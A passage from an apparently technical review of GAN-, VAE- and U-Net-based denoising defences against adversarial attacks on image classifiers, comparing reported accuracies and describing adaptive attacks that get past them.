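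These losses only require the output to look real. A generator could turn a cat into a convincing dog and still get a high score from the discriminator. The cycle-consistency loss is there to prevent this. It compares each image with the result of passing it through both generators, in either order:

cycle loss = E|x − G_A(G_B(x))| + E|x − G_B(G_A(x))|

If G_A turned both cats and dogs into dogs, G_B could not reliably turn only the original cats back, and the loss would be high. However, the loss does not fix the class of the intermediate image, since G_A could swap cats and dogs and G_B could swap them back without increasing the loss. This would do no harm as long as the classifier receives G_B's output, as He describes, because the loss compares that output directly with x.

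### Where attacked images enter training

A cleaning system based on CycleGAN would normally train on one collection of clean images and another of attacked images. In He's formulas, however, every image x comes from the same distribution P(X), the training samples. The formulas therefore do not show where attacked images enter training, and the description of the experiments mentions only the datasets' own training images.

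This is a serious gap because the printed losses have a trivial solution. If both generators return every image unchanged, the cycle loss is zero and the discriminators cannot distinguish generated images from real ones. Such generators may also copy a perturbation. Adding attacked images to P(X) would not help, because the cycle loss would then train the generators to reproduce them.

The losses also do not make one generator filter noise and the other restore detail, because G_A and G_B have the same design and the cycle loss applies them in both orders.

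Perhaps He and Singhal trained on attacked images in a way that the formulas don't show. Some of the robustness may also come from the retrained classifiers that vote on the reconstruction. These classifiers were trained on reconstructions with random flips, shifts of up to 20%, stretching and added Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.2, which is about 51 levels on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. According to He, these changes made the classifiers more resilient to perturbations, but He gives no accuracy without them. A classifier trained on this much noise could tolerate some of the perturbation that the generators fail to remove.

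### Skip connections and the detail they carry

Each generator is a U-Net, like the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. Skip connections copy features from the encoder's early layers past the bottleneck and stack them with the decoder's features. Early layers record edges, corners and colours, so the decoder doesn't have to rebuild these from the compressed code.

He tested the four skip connections by removing them one after another, apparently starting with the one that carries the finest detail. He added filters to the layers after each removed connection to keep the output sizes the same. The table gives the mean L1 distance, the sum of absolute pixel errors, between 10,000 unattacked test images and their reconstructions.

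| Network | Mean L1 distance | Average error per pixel value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 126.0 | 10.5 |
| Full Defense-CycleGAN | 54.3 | 4.5 |
| One connection removed | 103.9 | 8.6 |
| Two removed | 225.9 | 18.8 |
| Three removed | 358.6 | 29.8 |
| All four removed | 518.8 | 43.1 |

The dissertation does not name the dataset, so the last column assumes CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1. Fashion-MNIST is unlikely because its images have only 784 values, so a distance of 518.8 would mean an average error of 0.66 per value, more than a uniform mid-grey image could have.

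Removing one skip connection nearly doubled the error, and removing two made it larger than the VAE's. With all of them removed, the error was four times the VAE's, although both networks then had the same basic structure, a bottleneck without skip connections. He attributes this to the missing Gaussian constraint on the bottleneck. That is doubtful, because the KL term that imposes the constraint usually makes a VAE lose some detail. The difference may instead come from training, since the VAE is trained mainly to reproduce its input, while Defense-CycleGAN's generators are also trained against two discriminators. If the test used both generators in turn, each image also passed through two bottlenecks, which could have added to the error.

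The experiment shows that skip connections help to preserve clean images, but it does not measure noise removal.

### When detail and noise share a path

Skip connections carry fine texture past the bottleneck and can carry fine perturbations the same way. He did not repeat the ablation on attacked images, so the connections' effect on robust accuracy is unknown. On attacked photographs, Liao and colleagues' pixel-loss U-Net scored far below their bottleneck autoencoder.

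He later acknowledges that a strong perturbation can survive cleaning and add unwanted features to the object. The dissertation's next design, VQUNet, keeps the U-shaped network but replaces the features at every depth, including those passed along the skip connections, with the closest entries in a learned list. A small change to a feature then often has no effect, because the closest entry stays the same.

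The cycle loss can also preserve noise. Chu and colleagues noticed this in an aerial photograph of a white roof with black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the second generator restored the dots almost perfectly, because the first had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine pattern. Random noise with a spread of about three brightness levels was enough to ruin the reconstruction, as was JPEG compression, but smoother noise had little effect.

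Hiding information in this way lowers the cycle loss when many images of one kind correspond to a single image of the other. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* gives the same explanation. Cleaning can be such a case, because many attacked images share the same clean original. If the loss requires the network to recover the exact attacked image from the cleaned one, the cleaned image may have to carry a trace of the perturbation, which a denoiser should remove. The problem is smaller with one fixed attack such as FGSM, because a generator could learn to recompute the perturbation from the clean image.

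A generator that relies on faint patterns is also easy to manipulate. Chu and colleagues could make their generator produce almost any aerial photograph by adding a nearly invisible pattern to an unrelated map. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on. They note that similar attacks on VAEs need visible changes.

It is difficult to stop a network from hiding patterns in its images. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flips, colour changes and geometric distortions during training did not stop a face-editing network from hiding them. Random noise helped somewhat, but the generated faces lost much of their detail. The Defense-CycleGAN paper does not report a test for hidden patterns.

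### Training on pairs of attacked and clean images

Other GAN-based denoisers say explicitly how they use attacked images. The simplest is that of Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, which predates Defense-VAE and also trains on matched pairs. Its generator receives an FGSM image and learns to return the clean original:

loss = 0.7 · squared pixel error + 0.3 · adversarial loss

The generator has no skip connections. For digits and CIFAR-10, it shrinks the image with two layers and enlarges it again with two more.

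The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after cleaning. All attacks targeted only the classifier. FGSM used the training budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. The JSMA attack makes large changes to a few pixels.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% → 98.8% | 90.1% → 89.7% | 77.1% → 76.0% |
| FGSM | 3.7% → 97.2% | 22.2% → 73.6% | 27.1% → 59.9% |
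| CW | 0% → 98.5% | 0% → 69.5% | 0.3% → 73.9% |
| JSMA | 2.2% → 61.4% | 5.9% → 61.7% | 1.3% → 55.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, even though the denoiser trained only on attacked inputs. On digits, it removes CW perturbations as well as FGSM ones, but it does much worse on JSMA, which makes a few large changes that are very unlike the FGSM noise it trained on. The rows are not fully comparable because the classifiers differed. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier in the CW test scored only 79.8% on clean images.

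APE-GAN's CIFAR-10 result did not hold up well in a later test. In *CAP-GAN*, Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021) rebuilt APE-GAN and measured 49.5% accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 8/255, less than a third of the original 0.1. Accuracy was 55.3% under 40-step PGD and 30.8% under MI-FGSM. On clean images it was 84.2%, against 92.8% for the undefended classifier. The classifiers and training differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the original figures do not reliably indicate how the method performs elsewhere.

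### What a cycle adds to the training

*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) uses the cycle differently from He and Singhal. One generator in its system, CycleAdvGAN, learns to attack clean images and the other learns to clean attacked ones. Each outputs a change that the system adds to the input image. The cycle loss has one term for clean images and another for attacked images. A further loss uses the target classifier, which should mislabel the attacking generator's images and label the cleaned ones correctly.

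On digits, with ε = 0.3, CycleAdvGAN raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 98.1% for one classifier and from 10.5% to 92.5% for another. It was much less effective on CIFAR-10, even at ε = 0.03. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 10.3% to 54.8% with a ResNet and from 13.2% to 43.8% with a VGG network, although both scored about 85% on clean images. Under BIM, the defended classifiers reached only 44.8% and 38.6%. In each test, Jiang and colleagues had trained the denoiser on the same kind of attack it faced.

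Defense-CycleGAN argues that attack and defence improve each other when they train together. But it does not report how well the cleaning generator handles images from the attacker it trains with, or how much accuracy falls on clean images. It also does not include a version trained without the cycle, so the results do not show what the cycle contributes.

Kang and colleagues did make that comparison. Their CAP-GAN also has a generator in each direction, but only the cleaning one is used after training. Besides the least-squares and cycle losses, it has an identity loss, which penalises the cleaning generator for changing an already clean image. An attention loss directs the network to the parts of the image that distinguish clean from attacked examples. A class-score loss penalises differences between the classifier's scores for the cleaned image and for the original, much as in the feature-guided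 denoiser of Liao and colleagues.

CAP-GAN was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM images at ε = 8/255, and the table shows its accuracy with different losses. The attacks used the same ε and were generated using a separately trained copy of the classifier.

| Training losses | Clean | MI-FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, identity and cycle | 90.5% | 57.0% | 77.7% |
| The same, plus attention | 88.0% | 50.9% | 75.1% |
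| The same, plus class scores | 83.5% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| All losses, without the cycle | 82.4% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| All losses | 85.6% | 82.0% | 84.4% |

The first row is closest to Defense-CycleGAN, which uses adversarial and cycle losses but no classifier-based loss. Adding class scores raised accuracy under MI-FGSM by almost 22 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7. Adding the cycle loss to the others gained 3 to 4 points in every column. Kang and colleagues attribute this gain to more varied training, since the cycle also trains the cleaning generator on images that the other generator has altered.

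The complete CAP-GAN system has only a small advantage over Liao and colleagues' older, simpler denoiser, which has no GAN and no cycle. When the attacks used the target classifier itself, CAP-GAN did better under FGSM (82.5% to 81.6%) and MI-FGSM (81.5% to 79.0%). The older denoiser was about one point better under 40-step PGD and CW, and two points better on clean images.

### Shortcuts tested on attacked images

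A denoiser can have extra paths for detail without letting more noise through. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of their GAN-based denoiser with and without residual blocks. A residual block computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input x to give F(x) + x. If part of an image needs no correction, the block can pass it on unchanged.

Their generator starts from pix2pix, a U-Net for translating matched pairs of images, and adds seven residual blocks to each layer of the encoder. Its loss combines three terms:

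loss = adversarial loss + 100 · absolute pixel error + perceptual loss

The perceptual loss compares features from VGG19, a separate network already trained to classify photographs. It penalises differences in visible content but does not use the classifier under attack. The table gives robust accuracy with and without the residual blocks.

| Dataset | Attack | Without residual blocks | With residual blocks |
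|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 78.0% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet | CW | 61.7% | 71.6% |

The residual blocks helped in every case, most of all on photographs. Because the targets are clean images, training penalises any noise that a shortcut carries into the output. However, the versions with and without the blocks both had the U-Net's skip connections, and the blocks also make the network much larger, so the gain may come from the added size as much as from the shortcuts.

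The strength of the attacks is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues state a budget of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD on the three smaller datasets. But they report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 27 dB for CIFAR-10 images under FGSM, which corresponds to a typical change of only 0.04. Since FGSM moves almost every value by the full ε, a budget of 0.3 would give a ratio of about 11 dB. The perturbations were probably much smaller than stated.

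Zhang and colleagues also trained six denoisers on ImageNet, each on a single attack, and tested them with ε = 0.01. The denoiser trained on PGD scored 71.1% under PGD but only 27.8% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. The one trained on CW scored 61.9% under AutoAttack, and the one trained on AutoAttack itself scored 70.8%. A single denoiser trained on all six attacks did almost as well, at 70.4%. Every denoiser scored at least 70% under DeepFool, which was in none of the training sets. An attack's absence from the training set is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it will be, so a defender would have to test each new attack.

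## What the comparisons show across attacks and noise levels

Most teams test their denoiser with their own classifiers and attack settings, so results from separate papers can't be compared to find the best defence. He and Singhal ran several denoisers through the same tests in 2021, when they introduced the high-frequency-loss VAE (HFL-VAE), and again in 2022 for Defense-CycleGAN. A 2024 comparison from the same line of work added VQUNet, which replaces features with entries from a learned list.

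| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defence | HFL-VAE | Defense-CycleGAN | VQUNet |
| Rivals | Defense-VAE, Defense-GAN | HFL-VAE, Defense-VAE, Defense-GAN | Defense-CycleGAN, HFL-VAE, Defense-VAE |
| Classifier under attack | Three small convolutional networks, results averaged | Not named | One Wide-ResNet, 28 layers deep |
| Test images | 5,000 per test | 10,000 per dataset | Number attacked not stated |
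| Attacks | FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW | FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW | FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW |
| Source of the perturbations | The classifier itself | The classifier itself | Half from the classifier, half from three DenseNets |
| Voting | Yes | Yes | No |

All three comparisons used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. None of the attacks in the table took the denoiser into account. The DenseNet half of the 2024 images tests whether a perturbation computed on one network also fools another.

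### The stated margins

In 2021, He and Singhal reported that HFL-VAE beat Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN by an average of about 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Fashion-MNIST. HFL-VAE's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed above 93% across a wide range of noise levels.

In 2022, Defense-CycleGAN beat Defense-GAN and Defense-VAE by nearly 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and HFL-VAE by 5 to 13. It stayed above 80% on that dataset under CW, PGD and BIM, but He and Singhal did not claim this for FGSM. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored between 90% and 98%. All four defences exceeded 90% on Fashion-MNIST across a wide range of attacks, so that dataset hardly separates them.

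In a 2024 comparison, VQUNet had the highest accuracy on both datasets, under every attack and at every noise level. It was the only defence whose accuracy never fell below 90% on clothing images.

The three comparisons give few robust accuracy figures in numbers beyond these margins. The rest are plotted as curves, so a reader can't look up Defense-CycleGAN's accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, for example. An average over noise levels also depends on which levels the experimenters chose. If one defence leads another by 5 points at small ε and by 35 points at large ε, its average lead is 27.5 points over two small values and six large ones, but only 12.5 points over six small values and two large ones. The 2021 tests went up to at least ε = 0.15, so large perturbations may account for much of the 25-point margin.

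The comparisons also differ on clothing images. HFL-VAE stayed above 93% in the 2021 comparison, but in the 2024 one both HFL-VAE and Defense-CycleGAN fell below 90% when the noise was strong enough. The later comparison's lack of voting could explain the difference, as could its wider range of noise or its use of images attacked through other networks.

### Voting and stronger classifiers

Voting favoured the new defence in the first two comparisons, but by He and Singhal's own estimate it adds 3 to 5 points, far less than the leads of 25 and 30 points over the older systems. It matters more for Defense-CycleGAN's lead of 5 to 13 points over HFL-VAE. The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether the HFL-VAE figures in that comparison included voting. If they did not, voting could account for most of the lead at its lower end.

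The voters may have helped more than that estimate suggests, because they were much stronger networks than the classifiers under attack. The classifiers attacked in 2021 had two to six convolutional layers, while some of the twelve voters had 100 layers. Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN apparently had to pass their reconstructions to the small classifiers, so part of the 25-point lead may come from better classification rather than better reconstructions.

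He and Singhal plotted a fairer curve, for the original classifier alone on HFL-VAE's reconstructions, but gave no numbers for it. They estimated the gain from voting by comparing the vote with the average voter, so their estimate leaves out any advantage the average voter has over the small classifier.

The attacks also targeted the small classifiers, not the voters. Perturbations often weaken on a different network even without a denoiser, as they did on the undefended classifier in tests by Liao and colleagues. A defence that adds new networks after the attack images are made therefore gets some protection that doesn't come from denoising.

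That benefit shrinks when perturbations transfer well, as they apparently did in 2024. The undefended Wide-ResNet fell below 10% accuracy under every attack. Half of its test images came from DenseNets, so it must have labelled fewer than 20% of those correctly. The 2024 comparison is therefore a more demanding test than the use of transferred images might suggest. However, the published curves combine the two halves, so a defence that scored 90% on one half and 70% on the other would look the same as one that scored 80% on both.

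### How VQUNet limits a perturbation

VQUNet is a U-Net with a codebook at each depth. A codebook is a list of feature vectors that the network learns during training. The encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the network replaces each vector a with the closest codebook entry:

Q(a) = eₖ, where k is the index j that minimises ‖a − eⱼ‖

This step is called vector quantisation. The skip connections carry only the replacements, so fine detail has to pass through a codebook as well.

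Suppose each feature is a single number and the codebook contains 0, 1 and 3. A clean feature of 0.9 becomes 1. If an attack shifts it to 1.4, it still becomes 1, which removes the perturbation. If the attack shifts it to 2.1, it becomes 3, so a change of 1.2 in the feature changes the output by 2. A shift to 50 also gives 3. Quantisation therefore removes some changes, enlarges others and limits the largest.

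Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, which would leave the encoder untrained. During training, the network therefore computes the replacement as a + (Q(a) − a) and treats the part in brackets as a constant. The value is still Q(a), but the gradient can now flow through a. The loss is

loss = squared pixel error + encoder loss + codebook loss

The last two terms both measure the squared distance between the encoder's features and their codebook entries, but one reduces it by moving the features and the other by moving the entries. The pixel error compares the network's output with its clean input, and the description does not mention training on attacked images.

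Codebook entries tend to crowd together, so that most of them go unused. To spread them out, VQUNet gives each of the ten image classes its own group of entries. After each training step, it updates an entry θ using the average ē of the entries that images of that class selected at the same position:

new θ = 0.8 · old θ + 0.2 · ē

Under FGSM, VQUNet's reconstructions stayed closer to the clean images than those of a nearly identical network without quantisation. There is no accuracy figure for that second network, so it is unclear how much of VQUNet's lead comes from the codebooks.

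The group also counted how often an attack changed the choice of codebook entry. The share of changed entries rose fastest at low noise levels, then more slowly. The deeper layers, which describe larger parts of the image, kept more of their original entries. This fits VQUNet's flatter accuracy curves at high noise levels. It also suggests that quantisation helps less at the low noise levels that most CIFAR-10 tests use, where a little more noise changes many entries.

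### Accuracy on clean images

The most useful numbers in the three comparisons are for unattacked images. The 2024 tests measured the Wide-ResNet's accuracy before and after applying each denoiser, without voting.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Loss in points | Fashion-MNIST | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | – | 94.31% | – |
| VQUNet | 93.08% | 0.95 | 93.39% | 0.92 |
| Defense-CycleGAN | 91.78% | 2.25 | 93.13% | 1.18 |
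| HFL-VAE | 86.51% | 7.52 | 92.81% | 1.50 |
| Defense-VAE | 78.84% | 15.19 | 92.83% | 1.48 |

On CIFAR-10, Defense-VAE loses about 16 times as much accuracy as VQUNet. The two networks with skip connections lose the least, which fits the earlier measurements of reconstruction error.

The Fashion-MNIST figures are too close to rank. If the test used all 10,000 images, chance alone gives each figure a margin of about half a point either way. The best and worst denoisers differ by 0.58 points, and HFL-VAE and Defense-VAE differ by only two images. The group also trained each denoiser only once, so variation between training runs adds more uncertainty.

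The group also does not say whether it retrained a classifier on each rival denoiser's output, as it did for VQUNet. Li and Ji found that retraining raised Defense-VAE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, so using the same classifier for every denoiser could have put Defense-VAE at a disadvantage.

Clean accuracy for the same defence changed from one comparison to the next:

| Defence | Dataset | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
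|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | Not stated | about 91% | 94.0% |
| HFL-VAE | CIFAR-10 | about 91% | about 86% | 86.5% |
| Defense-CycleGAN | CIFAR-10 | – | about 91% | 91.8% |
| None | Fashion-MNIST | Not stated | about 97% | 94.3% |
| HFL-VAE | Fashion-MNIST | about 99% | about 92% | 92.8% |
| Defense-CycleGAN | Fashion-MNIST | – | about 97% | 93.1% |

Voting can explain HFL-VAE's drop on CIFAR-10. The 2021 figure was for the complete system, including voting, and subtracting voting's contribution of 3 to 5 points brings it close to the later results.

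The 99% on Fashion-MNIST is much harder to believe. It is 6 to 7 points above HFL-VAE's later scores, which is more than voting usually adds, and higher than the undefended classifier's score in either later comparison. One of the twelve voters in 2021 was a Wide-ResNet with the same depth and width as the 2024 classifier, which scored 94.3% on the original clothing images. Blurrier versions of those images are very unlikely to be so much easier to classify.

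One possible explanation is that the datasets were mixed up. A later description of the 2021 experiment calls Fashion-MNIST a set of handwritten digits, and 99% is an ordinary score on MNIST's handwritten digits. The mistake may only be in the wording, since the description of the 2022 tests uses the same phrase. Either way, the 5-point lead on Fashion-MNIST in 2021 is weak evidence.

In 2022, Defense-CycleGAN with voting matched the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images from both datasets. Without voting, it lost 2.25 points on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 comparison. In the 2022 system, the denoiser probably also lost some accuracy that voting then recovered.

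A denoiser can preserve accuracy on clean images and still fail to remove attacks. The autoencoder defence in *Defending Adversarial Examples via DNN Bottleneck Reinforcement* (2020) kept 93.22% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than VQUNet, while three competing defences scored between 86.94% and 91.30%. Yet its accuracy was 64.63% under FGSM and only 16.76% under BIM, where one of the competing defences reached 23.60%. Adding random noise during training improved its accuracy under both attacks but lowered its clean accuracy by about one point.

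### What "noise level" means for each attack

For FGSM, the noise level is simply ε. For the other attacks, it depends on settings that the three comparisons leave partly open.

CW has no perturbation budget, yet He and Singhal plotted its results against noise level, as they did for the other attacks. In 2022 and 2024, they used the CleverHans package and said they varied ε and left the other settings at their defaults. They didn't explain what ε controlled in CW.

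They may have rescaled each finished perturbation, as Guo and colleagues did, though only to make perturbations larger. Making them smaller would distort the results, because CW already searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. If an image needs a change of length 0.5, shrinking that change to 0.4 will often leave the image correctly labelled even without a defence, and the denoiser would wrongly get the credit.

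Other papers also set up CW differently. Li and Ji used four learning rates between 6 and 12, and Hwang and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps. A CW score from one of these papers can't be used to check a score from another.

Default settings can also weaken BIM and PGD at some noise levels, because the step size should suit ε. If the step is fixed at 0.05 and ε is 0.02, every step overshoots the budget, and clipping moves the pixel value back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack can then no longer make the small corrections that give it an advantage over FGSM. The comparisons do not give the step sizes, so the strength of these attacks at each point on the curves is unknown.

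FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks, seems to have been the hardest to clean up. It caused the drop in HFL-VAE's accuracy that began at about ε = 0.15, and Defense-CycleGAN's 80% claim covers only the other three attacks. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that, for PuVAE on clothing images, FGSM and its randomised form did the most damage and CW the least.

A likely reason is that BIM, PGD and CW fit their perturbations closely to one classifier. A denoiser changes the image enough to spoil that fit, even if it leaves much of the noise. FGSM at a large ε adds so much noise across the whole image that it also hides the object. High accuracy under PGD or CW in these comparisons is therefore less impressive than those attacks' reputation suggests.

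### Baselines run by someone else

He and Singhal's group ran every competing defence itself. This keeps the test conditions the same, but the results depend on how well the group reproduced each one, and such reproductions can vary widely.

Hwang and colleagues also re-ran several older defences. The table compares their results under FGSM at ε = 0.3 with the Defense-GAN paper's results, which Li and Ji reprint. The ranges cover different classifiers.

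| Defence and dataset | Defense-GAN paper | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Fashion-MNIST | 13.6–80.4% | 8.0–11.5% |
| MagNet, MNIST | 8.2–19.1% | 26.9–71.7% |
| Defense-GAN, Fashion-MNIST | 62.9–89.6% | 56.7–58.2% |

Adversarial training and Defense-GAN did worse in the later tests, while MagNet did much better. The attacks differed because Hwang and colleagues aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label instead of accepting any error. That is normally harder for the attacker, so it can't explain why two of the defences did worse. The differences between the earlier and later results are larger than most of the margins that He and Singhal report.

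He and Singhal's version of Defense-GAN does not look unusually weak, and any error in their baseline probably favoured Defense-GAN. In 2022, they put its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at under 80%, but also said that the three rival defences lost 6 to 10 points on clean images. These figures don't quite agree, because a drop from 91% to below 80% is more than 11 points, but both put Defense-GAN far above the 44% that Lin and colleagues measured. On clean clothing images, He and Singhal's version scored about 92%, compared with 81% in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

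Defense-VAE is harder to judge because its performance depends on the attacks used to train it. He and Singhal's group does not say which attacks or budgets it used for training. If it followed Li and Ji's recipe, clean images and weak perturbations were both outside the training range, and the 15-point loss on clean photographs would not be surprising. A 2026 reimplementation of Defense-VAE scored even lower on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 67.47%, so the low score is probably not due to one poor reproduction.

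### How much of the ranking survives

The ranking of the denoisers is best supported on clean CIFAR-10 images. VQUNet and Defense-CycleGAN preserve more of the information the classifier uses than HFL-VAE does, and HFL-VAE preserves more than Defense-VAE. Without voting, Defense-CycleGAN leads HFL-VAE by more than 5 points, and HFL-VAE leads Defense-VAE by more than 5 points. These three methods ranked in the same order in the 2022 comparison. VQUNet's lead over Defense-CycleGAN is only 1.3 points and comes from a single comparison. The denoisers have no consistent ranking on Fashion-MNIST.

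The ranking under attack is less certain. VQUNet came first in a test without voting, but only the group that designed it has run that test. The written results for 2024 don't rank the other three defences under attack, so the evidence that Defense-CycleGAN cleans attacked images better than HFL-VAE, and HFL-VAE better than Defense-VAE, comes mainly from comparisons that included voting. The leads over Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10 are too large for voting alone to explain, though stronger classifiers could account for an unknown part of them.

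No outside group in this literature has tested all these systems together. The closest independent comparison, *Emulated Autoencoder* (Le, 2022), covers the same basic network designs. It tested an autoencoder, a VAE and a U-Net on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs. All three were trained to remove small amounts of random noise added to clean images, so their training included no attacks. The classifiers were an EfficientNet, a ResNet and a VGG network, with five trained copies of each to even out chance differences.

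The comparison also included simple methods that need no training. Le's own proposal shrinks each image slightly and enlarges it again, which discards some fine detail. Le measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of images in a class that receive the correct label). On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifiers scored between 88% and 95% on clean images. PGD attacks reduced these scores to less than 1.5%.

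The autoencoder and the U-Net barely affected scores on clean images, but under PGD and DeepFool attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, they scored at least 10 points lower than resizing. The VAE did about as well as resizing under attack and lost around 6 points on clean images, compared with 4 for resizing. On CIFAR-100, where Le grouped the images into 20 broad classes, the VAE lost about 10 points on clean images. On traffic signs, it lost almost nothing on clean images and beat resizing by about 5 points under PGD and DeepFool.

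Le found the U-Net better on clean photographs and the VAE better on attacked ones. In He and Singhal's comparisons, Defense-CycleGAN, which is built from U-Nets, beats the VAEs on both clean and attacked images. The U-Net design alone can't explain that result, so Defense-CycleGAN's extra losses, its voters or differences in the attacks must have contributed.

Liao and colleagues found that how a U-Net is trained matters when they replaced the pixel loss they had been using. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), they had chosen a U-Net because an autoencoder's bottleneck blocks fine detail.

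FGSM was also an easier attack in Le's tests. All but one of the denoisers brought the CIFAR-10 score back above 80%, although their scores still differed under PGD and DeepFool. Le's perturbations were nearly invisible, whereas He and Singhal's noise levels ranged much higher. A single FGSM step does less damage than an iterative attack when the budget is small, but at large budgets it obscures the image with noise, so FGSM can become the harder attack.

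The ranking of defences can also change with noise level. Luo and Pfister compared their VAE with JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, under FGSM and its iterative form, with ε from 0 to 0.1. The VAE was more accurate in most cases, but JPEG at its lowest quality setting was more accurate when the perturbations were large. The VAE's margin over JPEG could be small. In one FGSM result that Le quotes from their paper, accuracy was 70% with the VAE, 68% with medium-quality JPEG and 22% with no defence.

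Le designed the resizing method and chose its settings using attacked images, so Le's comparison has some of the same weaknesses as He and Singhal's. But resizing and JPEG compression take very little computation and set a useful minimum standard. None of the three comparisons by He and Singhal's group includes either of them, so the margins over Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN don't show how much a trained denoiser improves on ordinary image compression.

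## Attacks computed through the denoiser and the classifier together

He and Singhal's group measured the leads they reported against attacks computed without the denoiser. An attacker with a copy of the denoiser can compute the perturbation through it and the classifier together. Most denoisers tested this way lose nearly all of their robust accuracy.

### Two networks as one

A denoiser g and a classifier h are both made of differentiable layers, so h(g(x)) is just a longer classifier with a gradient of its own. The chain rule gives that gradient as

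∇ₓ L(h(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · v

Here v is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the reconstruction, and J(x) measures how much each pixel of the reconstruction changes when each input pixel changes. Ordinary training software computes this product automatically. Li and Ji's joint tuning already backpropagates the classification gradient into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the backpropagation to the input image.

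Suppose a classifier scores a two-pixel image as 5x₁ − x₂ and changes its label if the score rises above 2.7. The clean image (0.6, 0.6) scores 2.4. With ε = 0.1, FGSM against the classifier alone raises the first pixel and lowers the second, because their weights have opposite signs. The resulting image, (0.7, 0.5), scores 3.0 and gets the wrong label.

A denoiser that replaces both pixels with their average turns (0.7, 0.5) back into (0.6, 0.6), and the attack fails. But the denoiser and classifier together compute the score 2x₁ + 2x₂. Both weights are positive, so FGSM applied to this combined score raises both pixels to 0.7, and the denoiser returns (0.7, 0.7) unchanged. The denoiser reduces the attack's effect on the score from 0.6 to 0.4, but the score is still 2.8 and the label is wrong again.

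A denoiser has to preserve the features that distinguish one class from another, so an attacker who changes those features can usually get the change past the denoiser. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacks often succeed just by following the gradient through a smooth denoiser and its classifier.

### Keeping the denoiser secret

Meng and Chen knew that an attacker with full knowledge could beat MagNet's autoencoder. They tried to prevent this by having the defender train several autoencoders and pick one at random, so the attacker doesn't know the chosen autoencoder's weights.

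Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that the attacker doesn't need access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and ran the CW attack to find one small change that fooled the classifier behind all 32 and got past the detectors. To leave a margin for error, they set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate. The resulting images also fooled the defender's system.

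They also attacked APE-GAN, the GAN denoiser trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. They used the released code and ran CW on the denoiser and classifier together. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change needed to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, over 1,000 test images per dataset.

| Defence | Dataset | Length without defence | Length with defence | Attack success with defence |
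|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 100% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 100% |

After the attacks, at most 1% of the digits and none of the photographs were still classified correctly. The attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation length, so each denoiser's benefit is measured by how much longer the perturbations had to be. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.45 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels, and one of length 0.72 changes each by a little over three. An FGSM perturbation at the usual limit of eight levels has a length of about 1.74.

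APE-GAN made some of the damage worse. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, but their reconstructions were 5.8 away. Carlini and Wagner saw that faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced in the reconstructions. The attack had found inputs that made the generator itself produce a bad picture. Gu and Rigazio had suspected a similar problem with their autoencoder in 2014.

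The U-Net of Liao and colleagues did no better, although its feature loss had made it much stronger than a pixel-loss denoiser against classifier-only attacks. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used existing techniques to reduce its accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at ε = 4/255. The best version had scored about 75% at that budget when the attacker knew only the classifier. Athalye and Carlini's attack could also impose a chosen wrong label more than 97% of the time.

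### Getting past Defense-GAN's search

Defense-GAN is harder to attack in this way because the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through the many steps of Defense-GAN's search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore tried two attacks that don't pass the gradient back through the search. They used MNIST because Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10.

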